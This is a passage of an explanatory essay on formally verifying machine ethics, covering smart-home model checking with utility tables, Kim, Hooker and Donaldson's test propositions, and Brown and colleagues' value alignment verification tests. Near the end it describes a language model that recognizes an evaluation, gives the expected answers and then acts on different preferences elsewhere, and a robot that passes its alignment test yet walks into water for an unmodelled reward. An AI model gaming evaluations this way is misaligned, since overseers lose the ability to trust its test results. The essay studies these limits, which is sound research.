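where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B(fire) means that the house believes there is a fire, and D(evacuate) means that it has attempted an evacuation. By default, people's safety has a utility of 50, being able to see has 10 and using electricity has −1. The checker proved the property both for a utilitarian house and for one that followed HERA's Kantian principle. The Kantian principle only rules actions out. On a quiet evening it is as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, so Juno used the utilitarian principle to choose among the actions that remained.

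The property is weaker than "everyone gets out of a burning house". It sets no deadline, and a house with a broken smoke detector satisfies it because the house never believes there is a fire. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) reports a similar problem with rules for using people's financial data. A solver found the rules consistent, but in the example it produced, nobody collected or used any data. The paper therefore includes tests showing that the rules exclude particular violations and permit data collection that meets every requirement. The house's designers could likewise check for a run in which a fire starts, the house detects it and people leave.

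### A fire at night

The slides contain a fuller version of the smart home that would not evacuate. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, leaving the house −1 and being safe 10. Being able to see has 2 or 0, depending on the context. The causal rules are:

- lights on := turn on the lights
- people can see := lights on ∨ daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt ∧ people can see
- people are safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger
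- danger := fire

The house follows the principle of double effect, which Dennis summarizes here as requiring a positive net balance and no intended bad consequences. Suppose a fire starts after dark, and that seeing has a utility of 2 in the evening and 0 at night. The totals are:

| Action | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|
| turn on the lights | −1 + 2 = 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| attempt an evacuation in the dark | 0 | 0 |
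| do both at once | −1 + 2 − 1 + 10 = 10 | −1 + 0 − 1 + 10 = 8 |

Juno takes one action at a time. In the evening, turning on the lights has a positive total, and once they are on, evacuating has a total of −1 + 10 = 9. At night, neither action has a positive total by itself, so the house does nothing.

Treating both steps as one action raises the night total to 8. But if the house intends its means, double effect forbids the evacuation, as it does in Dennis and Fisher's version. It would then forbid evacuating people even in daylight, because leaving also has a utility of −1. The 2021 model avoids the daylight problem by raising the utility of leaving to 0 when there is a fire.

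To make the house turn on the lights as a separate step, a designer could set the utility of seeing to 2 during a fire. But the night context sets it to 0, so the two contexts conflict during a fire at night. Changing the guard "night" to "night ∧ ¬fire" removes the conflict, and turning on the lights then has a total utility of 1. However, Juno treats anything missing from its beliefs as false, so if it hasn't detected the fire, ¬fire counts as true and the lights stay off.

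The evacuation property can also hold even if everyone stays inside. With the slides' numbers, a utilitarian house that takes one action at a time may attempt an evacuation in the dark, because attempting it and doing nothing both have a utility of 0. The attempt satisfies D(evacuate), but under the causal rules nobody leaves. A better property would require people to leave.

When the double effect house stays dark, its software is following the utility assignment, which does entail that verdict. The fault is that the assigned utilities don't reflect what the developers want, which is for people to get out. A model checker could reveal this by returning the night fire as a counterexample, but only if the developers had thought to specify a property about evacuation.

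*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes model checking as a way to confirm that a model "conforms to our intuitions about ethical action". In its example, a mother hasn't wrapped her Christmas presents. The house can turn on a video game, which is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet, and it can also remind the mother about the presents. The utilitarian principle favours the game alone, because the mother will then watch her favourite show. The Kantian principle favours the game with the reminder, because the child benefits from the presents. Double effect favours doing nothing, because the other options use something bad for the child as a means. A checker can confirm all three verdicts, but learning which of them the mother or the child would accept requires evidence about the family. Dennis and colleagues raise this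 problem in their ethics statement, where they ask whose values the system captures and who is left out of the consultation.

One source of evidence is the "ethical Turing test", which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses. The machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. Passing is evidence that the machine agrees with that ethicist, but the people in the house may all hold different views.

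### Test propositions

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) don't think it is enough for a system to match ethicists' judgments, partly because research finds professional ethicists as prone to bias as other people. They use logic to derive a "test proposition" from an ethical principle, then empirical research to investigate whether it is true. An action is ethical only if its test proposition is true.

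They begin with an action plan, which states an action and the agent's reasons for it. For example, driver a wants to join a main road and could do so by pushing into the traffic, so a pushes in without waiting for a gap. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, the test proposition for their utilitarian principle is

◇ₐ ∀X [ E(C, X) → u(C, A) ≥ u(C, X) ].

Here ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows, whereas in the house example ◇ meant "eventually". The function u gives the total expected utility, for everyone affected, of an action under the stated conditions. E(C, X) means that the alternative X is available to a under those conditions and passes two other ethical tests. The first requires that a's reasons would still apply if everyone acted on them, and the second that X not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. In the transplant dilemma,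 killing an unwilling donor would fail the second test, so the surgeon would never compare its utility with that of the other options.

Suppose that, for the driver, saving a minute has a utility of 1, a crash −1,000 and waiting 0. The chance of a crash might be 1 in 10,000 in a country where drivers expect others to push in. Pushing in then has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the test proposition is true if waiting is the only alternative. The chance might be 1 in 100 in a country where nobody expects it. The expected utility is then 1 − 10 = −9, so the proposition is false and pushing in is unethical. Researchers can find out which case applies by asking drivers what they consider acceptable.

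Kim and colleagues say that learning from observation "does none of the normative work" in their approach. The survey may seem to determine what is right, since the verdict changes with popular opinion and the logic requires only that the driver choose the best option. But drivers' opinions matter because they affect how others will react, and so how likely a crash is, not because they make pushing in right. On this account, utility is what the agent is rationally committed to valuing, rather than what people generally value. Someone who pursues happiness as an end in itself must, to be consistent, regard it as valuable for others too.

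This is a good reply about the chance of a crash, but it doesn't explain the −1,000. If a crash had a utility of only −50, pushing in would have an expected utility of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 even where nobody expects it, and the verdict would change. The consistency argument shows that other people's happiness counts, but not how many saved minutes outweigh a crash. A designer can't simply estimate that number from drivers' choices either, because Kim and colleagues deny that preferences are a source of ethical principles.

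In their 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues make the same point about utilities inferred from the Moral Machine. They note that leaving race out of the scenarios is itself an ethical choice, so the resulting values neither describe the culture accurately, since it may be prejudiced, nor come from ethical reasoning. They also acknowledge that a rational agent might maximize the utility of the worst-off person instead of the total, which they use as an approximation. Much of the moral judgment is therefore made in choosing what to value and how to combine utilities, and a test proposition takes both choices for granted.

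### Certifying a robot with a few questions

If a person's values are already available as a function, a prover can compare a robot's function with it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a "driver's test", a short list of questions that any aligned robot passes and any misaligned one fails. The functions they compare are reward functions, which give a number to each state the robot visits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If R is the person's reward function, a robot with policy π′ is aligned to within ε when

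V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where both values use R and V* is the highest value any policy can achieve. Alignment is exact when ε is 0. The robot doesn't need the same numbers as the person, as long as everything it might choose is also best by the person's numbers.

Brown and colleagues prove that a finite test can certify exact alignment under two main assumptions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it always maximizes its own reward. Both reward functions must also be weighted sums of the same known features:

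R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

This is the additive rule with features in place of literals. A feature can be as complicated as the designer likes, so a single feature could represent the loss of both village doctors.

The test comes from the person's best policy. Take any state, an action a that is best there and an action b that isn't. Let Φₐ list how much of each feature to expect after doing a and then following the person's best policy, and let Φ_b do the same for b. If the robot's weights are w′, the test requires

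w′ · (Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0

for every such state and pair of actions. The robot then also regards the person's best actions as better than all others, and since it is rational, it takes only those. The inequality has to be strict because a robot whose weights are all 0 considers every action equally good and might do anything.

Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the test can be short. In one example, a robot walks across an island where the goal cell has a reward of 50, each land cell −1 and each water cell −50. Two questions are enough: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more land cells, and whether it prefers land to water. A robot with rewards of 5, −0.1 and −5 passes, because dividing every reward by 10 doesn't change its preferences.

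Adding 2 to every reward, however, can change what the robot does. The rewards become 52, 1 and −48, so a longer walk on land earns more, and a robot that gives enough weight to later rewards may never go to the goal. It still prefers land to water, but it fails the question about reaching the goal. On an interval scale, adding a constant changes nothing if every complete outcome gets it once, but here a longer route gets it more often.

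The tester can also ask the robot for its weights directly, or ask for its rewards in at most k suitable states and solve for the weights. All these methods assume that the robot's answers reflect the same function that controls its behaviour.

### When the assumptions fail

If the tester knows nothing about the robot's policy and can only watch its actions, no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random, since it might happen to choose a best action every time. A robot that makes a wrong choice only 1% of the time is harder to detect, because it has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 independent observations.

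The certificate can also be wrong if the robot cares about a feature that the person didn't include. Suppose the island robot also collects shells, with a reward of 200 each. If neither question involves a route with shells, the robot passes both and then walks into the water to get a shell. Brown and colleagues point to techniques that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's instructions and ask for new ones. These techniques help when the robot lacks one of the person's features, but this robot has an extra one.

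Most people can't write down their reward function, so the tester has to estimate it from their choices. In a driving simulation with an artificial "human" whose rewards the researchers knew, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. The proof applies to whatever reward function the tester supplies, so the tester also needs evidence that the function reflects the person's preferences.

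A test on one island also gives little evidence about the next. Brown and colleagues show that two queries can establish approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards. But the tester must design the test environments, and each query must reveal the robot's entire best policy, which contains a million choices if there are a million states.

More recent work is mostly about systems that don't meet these assumptions. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that can recognize an evaluation. If two models behave identically in every evaluation, no finite set of behavioural tests can show which has the intended values. A model that recognizes a preference test could give the expected answers and then act on different preferences elsewhere. The tests still provide evidence about behaviour under similar conditions.

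*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) looks for limits that remain even when the verifier knows the system completely. In one setting, no program can decide every case. In another, which involves a fixed finite structure, a program can decide every case, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, as is checking a utilitarian plan. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that such results leave room for guarantees about restricted systems. A smart home with a short list of contexts is one such system, because a model checker can go through them all.

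Some researchers are still extending formal methods. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes checking ethical properties throughout a system's development instead of only at the end. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses the proof assistant Lean to study reward functions learned from people's preferences, and claims guarantees "from data to aligned behavior". The published code is incomplete at a crucial point, with a comment that a full implementation would construct the utility function. Even a complete version would mainly show that the learned preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require consistent choices between gambles but don't rule out prejudiced preferences.

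Agreement can also end. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, concludes that human values change, so an aligned system won't stay aligned forever. Dennis and colleagues expect this in the smart home, where parents may change their minds about how much time children should spend on video games. If the utilities stay the same, the proof that the house evacuates people in a fire is still valid, but the house's developers have to ask the parents again about the games.
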